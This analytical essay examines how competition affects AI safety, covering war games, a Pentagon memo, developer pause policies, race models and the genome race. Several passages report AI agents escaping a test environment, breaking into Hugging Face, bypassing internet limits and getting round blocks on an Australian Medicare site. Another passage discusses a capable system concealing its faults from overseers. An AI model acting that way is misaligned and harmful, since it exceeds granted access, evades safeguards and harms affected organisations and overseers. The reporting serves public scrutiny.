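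Three facilitators looked back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They recalled that company teams spent much time persuading governments that safety mattered but often neglected it in their own research. As the most advanced AI came within reach, these teams hurried to fill the gaps or tried to get governments to share the cost. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such a system the option of waiting. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

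In quite a few games, the bloc in second place used hacking or military force to stop the leader from finishing, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Companies generally sided with their own governments. The United States rarely nationalised companies fully. Late in the game, its government more often formed a partnership with a company, which usually kept the final say over deployment while the state provided military protection.

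This is weak evidence about how real companies and governments would behave, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues partly acknowledge. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account relies on memory. They also helped design the game, decided the outcome of players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had discussed their experiences for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent witnesses.

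Some of the patterns partly reflect the game's rules. The designers arranged the game so that companies would outpace any government that didn't act early. An American team that tried to nationalise a company also had to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. These checks partly explain why American nationalisation was rare.

The players weren't typical executives or officials either. Most heard about the game by word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. Even people who knew the dangers rushed when they ran a company in the game. But they may have been acting out a story they already knew, and they didn't have to live with the consequences. In some games, players did pause development before the most advanced stage, and those games often went better.

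### The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior Pentagon officials and commanders a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In it, he describes military AI as a race, concludes that "speed wins", and asks them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth doesn't estimate either risk or say how badly aligned a system would have to be before the balance changed. He also tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

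Hegseth wants the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and his list of obstacles to remove includes testing, evaluation and certification. Seven showcase projects have six months to produce a first demonstration and must report each month on how quickly they deploy. Later funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to missions. The public text of the memorandum sets no minimum standard for safety testing, though there is also a classified annex.

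Hegseth made the same point in a speech, saying that the department now treated barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy has since adopted the trade-off between delay and imperfect alignment in its own strategy. In June 2026 President Trump directed national security agencies in general to speed up their adoption of AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

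The memorandum is the clearest case of a competitor accepting more risk and giving a race as the reason. However, it is only an order, and it doesn't show which tests, if any, officers have skipped. It also mostly concerns the use of AI. The Pentagon is hurrying to install frontier models that private developers have built and, to some degree, tested. The extra danger is that the military will use these models before anyone has checked how they behave in military work.

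Some of the haste may simply be impatience with a slow bureaucracy. A department that relies on two-year-old models could move much faster without being reckless. But going from two years to a 30-day target is a large jump, and the target applies no matter how unfamiliar the new model is.

Security and rivalry are hard to separate for an army, because its rival is also the threat to its security. In the debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the side defending rapid development argued that the most dangerous risk was technological inferiority. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to the whole industry in September 2026, when he ruled out a pause by saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

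Commercial competition explains less of the Pentagon's haste, because the Pentagon has no AI products to sell, but it still contributes. Hegseth describes the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". He also claims that the American military is already ahead of its adversaries, none of which he names, yet he orders his department to go faster. This suggests that the side in the lead may take risks too.

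### Anthropic's changed promise

Private developers have more mixed motives, because they compete for customers and investors as well as for AGI. Anthropic used to promise that if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle, it would temporarily stop training more powerful ones until its safety procedures caught up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

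Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect with an appendix entitled "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to *The end of voluntary pauses*, published that month in the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Like the players who relaxed after pulling ahead, the company would be more willing to stop if it had a comfortable lead.

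Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, summarises the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the overall danger depends on what every developer does, so less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that mentions "heightened competition" and blames a lack of effective regulation.

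This is good evidence that a developer loosened a safety promise at least partly because of its rivals, which were other developers and not an army. It isn't evidence that Anthropic skipped any particular piece of safety work. It is also hard to separate concern about reckless rivals from concern about money. A long pause would cost Anthropic revenue and might frighten investors, and a company worried only about money would have changed its policy in the same way. The explanation that Anthropic must stay ahead for the sake of safety is more flattering, though it may also be true.

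### When developers did stop

Developers sometimes pause work despite competition. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development. In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

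Six months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic also announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 31 August 2026). This was a narrower step than the old promise, which would have applied to all training of more powerful models. It still shows that a developer's written policy is an imperfect guide to what the developer will do.

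OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access. The pause covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions, according to a September 2026 Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

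These decisions count against the strongest version of the racing argument. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested earlier in the year that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. But OpenAI slowed down, at least briefly, even though it had strong competitors close by and no law required it to. Two weeks is a significant delay when rivals release new models every few weeks.

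But most of the pauses followed visible failures, and the summer ones were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after restarting its largest training run. Commercial interest could explain much of this restraint, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and lost customers. Security was also a motive, since the same failures could endanger government systems. Neither motive would necessarily lead to precautions against a danger that had not yet caused trouble.

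OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, before the model reached the public, and gave up a release that could have brought in money. This decision is harder to explain if competition outweighs caution. But customers would soon have noticed an agent that went beyond its instructions, so a company might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone. A better test of whether caution can outweigh competition would be a developer giving up a popular product because of a rare failure that its customers were unlikely to discover.

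Some insiders think competition is leading companies to rush anyway. Axios reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he thought it and OpenAI were racing to build systems that might be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed his warning about the danger but believed the company was trying its best. Both men know far more than outsiders about how Anthropic works, but they can't observe how carefully it would have worked without competition from OpenAI.

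## How a race encourages secrecy, and what secrecy does to the risk

Coxon and Hubinger could disagree about how carefully Anthropic works because both had seen its work from inside. Most other people have to rely on what developers choose to publish, and a race gives developers reasons to publish less. A rival that learns how far a project has got might copy it, speed up or try to stop it.

It is unclear whether secrecy makes a race more dangerous overall. Secrecy hides mistakes from people who might catch them, but it also hides how close the race is, and rivals who know that a race is close are tempted to cut corners on safety.

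### Secrets inside a company

A private developer protects its training methods as trade secrets. It also guards each model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Ordinary commercial competition is enough to explain both.

A developer can also finish a model and keep it secret. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) guesses that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. Developers spend some of that time on safety tests, so the delay alone doesn't prove that they are hiding a model.

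Before releasing a model, its developer can use it in-house, which is known as internal deployment. A model that writes code and runs experiments can help build its successor without customers or rivals knowing. A race for customers tends to shorten the time before release, because an unreleased model earns nothing. But a race to AGI could lengthen it, because the best use of a model that can do AI research may be to build the next one. The AI Futures Project expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep their model secret for longer than usual, even while using it to automate their research, because they would fear a public backlash, harder competition or a forced shutdown.

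Competition sometimes encourages disclosure instead. According to the literature review in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), firms may reveal interim results to show their strength and commitment, or to persuade cautious competitors to give up. A developer that needs investors has another reason to publicise its progress, so it may advertise what its model can do while hiding how it works and where it fails.

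### Secrets inside a military programme

Armed forces have a stronger tool in classification. Officials can classify information if its release would damage national security, and then only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. In the United States, anyone who passes it to outsiders can go to prison. The most sensitive programmes have their own lists of approved people, so even a general with a top-secret clearance may know nothing about them.

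A military programme has no customers or investors to impress. It may want foreign rivals to know that it has a powerful system, in order to deter them, but it has strong reason to hide the system's weaknesses.

Commercial and military secrecy can overlap. When a company supplies a model to a classified network, it hides its methods from the military, and most of its staff are not allowed to know how the military uses the model. If a fault appears only in military work, the engineers who could fix it may be slow to learn of it.

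### Who can still inspect the work

Outsiders can find out what a private company is doing in several ways. Regulators can demand documents, and some laws now cover unreleased models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. It also protects certain employees who report such dangers. Legislators can summon executives, and people who sue a company can obtain its internal documents. Employees can resign and speak out, as Coxon did, although confidentiality agreements limit what they may reveal.

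Independent researchers can test a released model, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one, and even with permission they may not be able to test it properly. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the model's safeguards on any dangerous request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had no independent confirmation of the fix.

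In a classified programme, most of these people would need a clearance before they could ask a useful question. The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems that serve only military purposes. In the United States, the Pentagon's inspector general and several committees of Congress can examine secret work, but the Pentagon may limit its reports on the most sensitive programmes to the committees' senior members. The government can ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret. Staff who see wrongdoing can lawfully report classified details to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees, but not to a newspaper.

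An inspector with security clearance may see more of a military programme than any regulator would see inside a company. But few inspectors have clearance, and even fewer of them could judge whether an unfamiliar AI system is safe. Secrecy rules exclude the outside specialists who might help.

A private project could also end up under state secrecy without becoming a military one. The AI Futures Project predicts that the leaders of a secret AGI project would tell the president about it, even if their motives were selfish, because a president who first learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down. One who already knew would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. This prediction is a guess about motives, and no known case tests it.

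### Are rivals safer knowing less about each other?

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues is safest when no team knows even its own capability. Secrecy can't create that ignorance, because a team that hides its progress from rivals still knows its own. The effect of secrecy is the difference between two other versions of the model, one with private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and one with public information, where each team knows everyone's.

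Take two teams with private information. A team of capability x is the stronger one with probability x/µ, where µ is the highest possible capability. That is also the probability that it wins and suffers from any extra risk it has taken. A weak team therefore has little to lose by being reckless, and a strong team has more. In equilibrium a team chooses

s = x/(1 + e)

if x is less than 1 + e, and total safety otherwise. The stronger team always wins. Averaging over the winner's possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster:

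- 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if µ is less than 1 + e
- (1 + e)²/(3µ²) if µ is at least 1 + e

With public information, the leader's safety depends on its lead, ∆. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety below s − ∆, so winning would be worth at most s − ∆ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore stays out of the fight as long as s is no more than ∆/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or total safety if ∆ is at least e. The chance of disaster is then

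- 1 − µ/(3e) if µ is less than e
- 1 − µ/(3e) + (µ − e)³/(3eµ²) if µ is at least e

These formulas give the following results:

| Enmity (e) | Highest capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Keeping their capabilities secret from each other makes the two teams safer at e = 1 and µ = 2, but less safe at e = 0.5 and µ = 1.

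The reason is that a winner is reckless under private information if it knows it is weak, and under public information if it knows its rival is close behind. Suppose e = 1 and µ = 2, and the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3. A leader that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.75. If it learns that its lead is only 0.2, it lowers its safety level to 0.2.

Suppose e = 0.5 and µ = 1, with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A leader that can't see its rival's capability chooses a safety level of about 0.53, because the rival could be just behind. If it could see its lead of 0.6, it would choose total safety. When capabilities are public, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 also halves the lead a team needs to choose total safety, from 1 to 0.5. When they are private, the capability a team needs falls only from 2 to 1.5. Lower enmity therefore helps more when rivals can see each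 other's capabilities.

A higher µ favours secrecy. With private information, a race is dangerous only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ², while the chance that the two teams are close together falls only as 1/µ. This is why private information becomes safer again in the table's last row, even though enmity is still 0.5.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but secrecy can also reverse this effect. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, when each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues find no such exception when capabilities are public.

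If cutting corners brings large gains in speed, the model tends to favour openness between a private developer and its own country's military, which may not regard each other's success as a catastrophe. It tends to favour secrecy between bitter enemies, unless skill matters so little that secrecy and openness are equally bad.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In this model the team with the highest c − s always wins, however small its lead, so a team that can see a close rival gains a lot from a small cut in safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine what happens when luck plays a larger part. They study states racing to use a powerful and dangerous military technology, and vary the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

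A standard formula for such contests gives the leader's chance of winning as 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where d is its lead in performance and m is decisiveness. If m is 50, a project with a lead of 0.1 wins 99% of the time. If m is 5, it wins 62% of the time, so sacrificing safety to gain that lead is much less worthwhile.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close drastically cut safety. In highly decisive races, the second effect outweighs the first.

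It is unclear which case fits AI. The best-equipped project may be nearly sure to win if progress comes mainly from running known methods on more chips, but a small lead matters less if progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. All these results also assume that public information is accurate. Real rivals rely on leaks, boasts and guesses, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that people who see only public information probably have a flawed picture of the race. A state that wrongly believes a secret foreign programme is about to win could act as recklessly as a state whose belief is correct.

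Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which a losing team, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, whatever the teams know. Teams that are behind have more reason to neglect safety, and each team can leave some of the precautions to the other. A secret military programme could therefore be dangerous even if it came second.

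### Hidden progress and broken promises

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models what firms know about whether a rival has kept a promise to slow down, which is different from knowing how capable the rival is. In the model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can avoid all risk by pacing, which means both advancing at speed g.

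Suppose each firm keeps its newest model internal for a time L, and its rival sees the model only when it is deployed. Let g be the speed at which safety knowledge advances, as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. A firm that secretly goes at full speed gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond. If safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed and models stay internal for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival can retaliate by racing too, but this does not remove the lead.

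Whether this lead ruins pacing depends on how likely a disaster is. In one of the paper's illustrations, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, firms discount the future at a rate of 3, and g is a half. Suppose also that disaster strikes at a constant rate, λ, whenever capability is ahead of safety. Pacing is then impossible if λ is below 0.5, and possible with any lag if λ is 1 or more. In between, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.09 units of time (the unit is arbitrary) if λ is 0.6, and about 0.61 if λ is 0.9. So when a disaster is less likely, each firm has to see sooner what the other is doing for pacing to be possible.

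Shorter lags make pacing possible but don't guarantee it, because it is an equilibrium for both firms to race at every lag. A military programme might never show its AI systems to anyone, which amounts to an endless lag in this model. The model also assumes that hidden systems are harmless until they are deployed. That assumption understates the risk, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

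Faster news can even do harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival finding out in time to follow. With faster news, each firm is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If the firms trust each other only moderately, this temptation can destroy an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once. Even faster news restores that arrangement. If they trust each other very little, they race to disaster.

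Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a parallel with nuclear arms control. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) concludes that a slowdown would require developers to share information about their progress and outsiders to have ways of checking it. But an inspection that shows a rival is keeping its promise may also show that the rival is close behind. Knowing that a rival is keeping its promise can support restraint in the Fudenberg and Koh models, but knowing that it is close behind can end restraint in the Armstrong model.

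### The case against training AGI in secret

None of these models includes the people who might find a mistake. Those people are central to the AI Futures Project's argument that a secret project would probably produce AI that its overseers wrongly believed to be safe.

In a secret AGI project, only a few dozen people would check whether the system did what its makers intended. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously and which fixes were worth making. They would be in a hurry and would have staked their reputations on the project. Ordinary use would reveal some faults. But a system more capable than its overseers could have faults that lead it to hide them, and one such fault might be catastrophic. The AI Futures Project argues that thousands of outside researchers, if they could study the system, would have a better chance of finding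 the fault in time.

The weakest assumption is that more people would find what the insiders missed. Outside researchers do find flaws, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.5, but a jailbreak is obvious as soon as it works. Ten thousand researchers might be no more likely than fifty to find a fault that a system actively conceals, although the project's leaders would find it harder to ignore the larger group.

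One objection to openness is that it helps thieves and rivals. In the simulation games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, players very often stole model weights or secret methods, and the researchers warn that such thefts could help turn a race in its late stages into a war. Even an announcement without technical details can help a competitor. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* reviews research in which one firm's early success can help another by revealing that the problem is easier than it looked. A military that learned AGI was possible might start a programme it would otherwise have thought hopeless.

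The AI Futures Project post says its author used to oppose openness on similar grounds, but came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. The post also expects the Chinese government to learn through spying whatever the American public is told, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. In her introduction to an interview with the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez says security experts at major AI companies have told him that China has probably already got into their systems. The companies reportedly haven't adopted the measures that might keep it out, because those would slow them down against competitors.

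This is second-hand testimony from unnamed people. If it is right, a race could produce the worst combination: developers hide their work from the public but fail to hide it from foreign spies. The argument is weaker for domestic competitors, which probably don't spy on each other as well as a state can. They might learn something new from an announcement, which would give them a reason to hurry.

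### What a developer needs to hide

Specifying what a project keeps secret resolves much of this disagreement. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can remove the model's safeguards. Publishing training methods helps rivals catch up. There is a good safety case for keeping both secret, and even the AI Futures Project wants to keep weights away from terrorists.

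Capabilities are a harder case because outsiders need to know what an AI system can do in order to prepare for it, but the news may also spur rivals on. Models of AI races give different answers about which effect is larger. Information about risks and incidents, such as a report that a system deceived its testers or got out of its test environment, does little to help a competitor build a faster system and may help it avoid the same accident.

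Writing about the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026, Clark said that OpenAI appeared to have kept training the same model after its agents had hacked the company's own infrastructure, though he stressed that he had no inside knowledge. He urged OpenAI to explain what it had done. Clark works for a competitor and may be biased against OpenAI, but OpenAI could have answered him without revealing its weights or methods. It published a technical report on the incident later that month.

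A case in Australia shows how long an incident can stay hidden from the people it affects. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. It got round repeated blocks on a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public. OpenAI described the material as aggregate statistics and internal file names, and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia, which runs the site, has said the agent also wrote files to an internal server. That claim was still under investigation when Tom's Hardware published *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

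OpenAI didn't notice the episode for at least six weeks. It discovered it in August, while reviewing its models' activity for misbehaviour, and told Services Australia between ten days and almost six weeks later, on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI attributed the delay in telling the agency to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's procedures weren't good enough.

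On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incident reports, none of them about the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware suggests this was because the framework puts incidents affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track". It makes sense to delay public reports of this kind because they might lead attackers to a weakness that the victim hasn't repaired. That reason doesn't apply to privately warning the victim, who can't repair a weakness without knowing about it.

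The Australian government was slow too. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and Services Australia took five days to alert the national cybersecurity centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show further delays and worries in Canberra.

These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI held back the news because it was racing anyone. Poor procedures, legal caution or embarrassment could each explain the delay, even at a company without competitors. But the agent ran on an internal model in an internal test, and Australia learned what had happened because OpenAI looked for misbehaviour and reported it. A military programme that found its own agent inside a foreign government's computers might classify the discovery and tell nobody.

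## A company against a public programme: the human genome

No military programme is known to have raced a private developer to AGI, so evidence about such a contest must come from other fields. The best documented race between a company and a state-funded programme took place in biology. In May 1998 a new firm, Celera, announced that it would read the whole human genome within three years. The Human Genome Project, an international effort funded mostly by governments and a charity, had begun in 1990 and expected to finish in 2005.

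The case is a limited guide to military programmes because the public genome programme was civilian and released its results free every day, which a military programme would hardly do. The product was also harmless. A mistake in a published DNA sequence might waste a laboratory's time, but researchers could correct it in the next version. The race can therefore show whether a company's challenge makes a public programme hurry, whether hurrying lowers the quality of its work, and what harm it does when one side restricts access to its results, but not whether competitors would neglect precautions against a disaster.

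### Two ways to read a genome

The human genome is a string of about three billion chemical letters, or bases. The machines of the 1990s could read only several hundred at a time, so both sides had to break DNA into fragments, read them and work out how they fitted together.

The public project first cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 bases and mapped where each one belonged. It then broke up each piece, read the fragments and reassembled them by computer. Specialists then filled the gaps and settled the discrepancies. Celera's founder, the biologist Craig Venter, skipped the mapping and used whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which broke up the entire genome at once and reassembled it by computer.

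This was faster and cheaper, but the genome is full of repeated stretches, so many fragments fit in several places. The new five-year plan, *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, 1998), warned that the method might cause "significant assembly problems". *Life Will Never Be the Same* (Strivens, 2000) reported that specialists were still arguing in May 2000 about whether it would work on large genomes.

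*Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* puts the cost of the public project at $3 billion, while most accounts put Celera's at about $300 million. This tenfold gap exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the public money also paid for maps, better technology, the genomes of other species and research on ethics, and Celera used the public data in its own assembly. In fiscal 1998, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent about $170 million on the project, or 1.25% of its budget.

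### The public side changes its timetable

At first, scientists on the public side insisted that Celera was no real challenge and would produce, at best, a rough draft full of holes, according to The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. That September, with about 6% of the genome finished, they said they would produce a draft of their own by the end of 2001, roughly Celera's deadline. The complete sequence would follow by the end of 2003, two years earlier than planned.

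The draft was to cover at least 90% of the genome with at most one error in every 100 bases, compared with one in 10,000 for the finished sequence. In March 1999 the project moved the draft's deadline forward again, from December 2001 to spring 2000. In *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*, Russo described the project as having private competitors "nipping at its heels".

A summary published by the Human Genome Project credited the earlier finishing date to advances in technology, experience from pilot projects and the work of international partners, rather than to competition. There is some evidence for this. The planners had been working on the new goals for about a year, and presented a draft at a public meeting in the same month that Celera announced its plan. The Department of Energy's account, *Human Genome Research*, adds that the project had spent its early years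 making its methods 10 to 20 times more efficient before sequencing on a large scale, so it was due to speed up anyway. Both sides also bought a new generation of sequencing machines from Celera's parent company.

Rivalry with Celera probably accounts for most of the public project's hurry over the draft. The project had aimed for a near-perfect sequence, but it decided to release a rough one first, with a deadline that initially matched Celera's and was later moved ahead of it. Better machines don't explain these decisions nearly as well. The effect of rivalry on the 2003 finishing date is much less certain, because nobody knows when the public project would have finished without Celera.

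### The quarrel over access

The leaders of the public project had agreed at a meeting in Bermuda in 1996 to post new human sequences online within 24 hours. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the practice to researchers studying a nematode worm, who had shared data rapidly to check its quality and coordinate their work. In the human project, the practice was also a response to fears that gene patents would hold up research. The rule held partly because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, supported it and together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing.

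Celera planned to release data every three months and sell access to a database. When the public side complained, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", as quoted in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. He added that a company didn't have to release anything.

Celera could therefore download the public project's work every morning, while the public scientists had to guess how far Celera had got. Most formal models of secrecy in races assume that the competitors are equally open or equally closed, so they don't cover this case. The public project's openness gave Celera free data but also reduced what it could sell, since customers had little reason to pay for a gene that was already online.

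The rivals were also less separate than they looked. Celera assembled its genome by combining its own fragments with data shared by the public project, according to *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism*. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera had relied on their data so heavily that it hadn't proved its method worked, but Celera's scientists rejected this.

### A shared announcement and an unfinished genome

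On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced at the White House that both teams had produced a first survey of the genome. Venter stood beside him with Francis Collins, who led the public project in the United States. Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy had brokered the truce in private meetings at his home.

Neither side had a finished genome. At a meeting the month before, the public side had reported that 85% was in draft. The truce didn't settle the quarrel over access. *Science* agreed to publish Celera's paper and let the company keep the data on its own website, and the public project's leaders objected and sent their paper to *Nature*. Both papers appeared in February 2001. According to BioCentury's *Celera Genomics Group, International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium other research news*, Celera reported sequencing 94% of the gene-containing part of the genome, and the public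 consortium reported 96%.

Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome. The public project carried on and declared its sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule. In a 2004 paper the consortium reported that the sequence covered about 99% of the gene-containing part of the genome, with about one error per 100,000 bases, ten times better than the standard set in 1998. It counted 341 remaining gaps, compared with about 150,000 in the draft.

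Competition thus lowered the quality of the public project's first release, as the theory of rushing would predict, but not that of the final product. Collins and colleagues had planned for this. They held the individual readings in the draft to the same standard as those in the finished sequence, so that later work could build on them, and they told users that the draft would have gaps. Scientists could already use the draft to hunt for genes.

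That arrangement depended on the public funders being willing to pay for more than two years of further work after Celera stopped and the race was over. It also depended on the rough draft doing no harm before it was corrected. A developer that released a dangerous AI system early might not get the chance to fix it later.

### What the restrictions cost

Between 2001 and 2003, some genes were in Celera's database but not yet in the public one. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams used these genes to measure how private control affected later research.

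Celera protected these genes by contract. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute them. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities and non-profit institutes $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on a gene ended when the public project resequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

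Of 27,882 known genes, Williams identified 1,682 that only Celera had sequenced by 2001. She first compared them with 2,851 other genes sequenced in 2001. The table's last column gives the difference after she adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001. For the smaller estimate, she also adjusted for the gene's location in the genome.

| Outcome | Celera genes | Other genes | Adjusted difference |
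|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers linking the gene to a trait or disease, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease by 2009 | 40% | 56% | 13 to 16 points |
| A well-established link by 2009 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 1.4 to 1.7 points |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% | 1.3 to 1.4 points |

The adjustment matters because the public project had targeted medically important genes first, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. Celera was left with genes that looked less promising, which scientists would probably have studied less anyway. Williams puts the damage at a 20 to 30% reduction in later research and product development. That is a fair middle figure, but the size of the effect varies by outcome. Relative to the average for all genes, the adjusted difference is only 12 to 15% for papers, and 28 to 35% for tentative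 links.

Earlier publications don't reflect everything that made a gene attractive, so Williams also followed the same genes over time. While a gene was under Celera's control, it attracted 0.11 fewer papers a year, or about 45% fewer relative to the average gene. Publications rose in the first year after a gene became free and stayed at the higher level. If scientists had been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended, publications should have surged only briefly.

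Her third test used only Celera's genes and compared the 1,047 that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier publications didn't predict which group a gene fell into, so the two groups were probably alike to begin with. The second group soon attracted as many papers a year as the first, but scientists still knew less about it at the end of the decade. This pattern is consistent with an extra year of restrictions setting research on a gene back by a year that was never made up. The evidence is not very secure, however, because the difference between the groups was statistically significant at the 5% level only in 2007 and 2008.

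The restrictions affected even academics, who could use the data free of charge, because some were unsure what the contract allowed. One scientist told Williams she didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies had to describe their ideas to Celera to negotiate a licence, and they worried that Celera, which was developing gene-based products itself, might copy those ideas.

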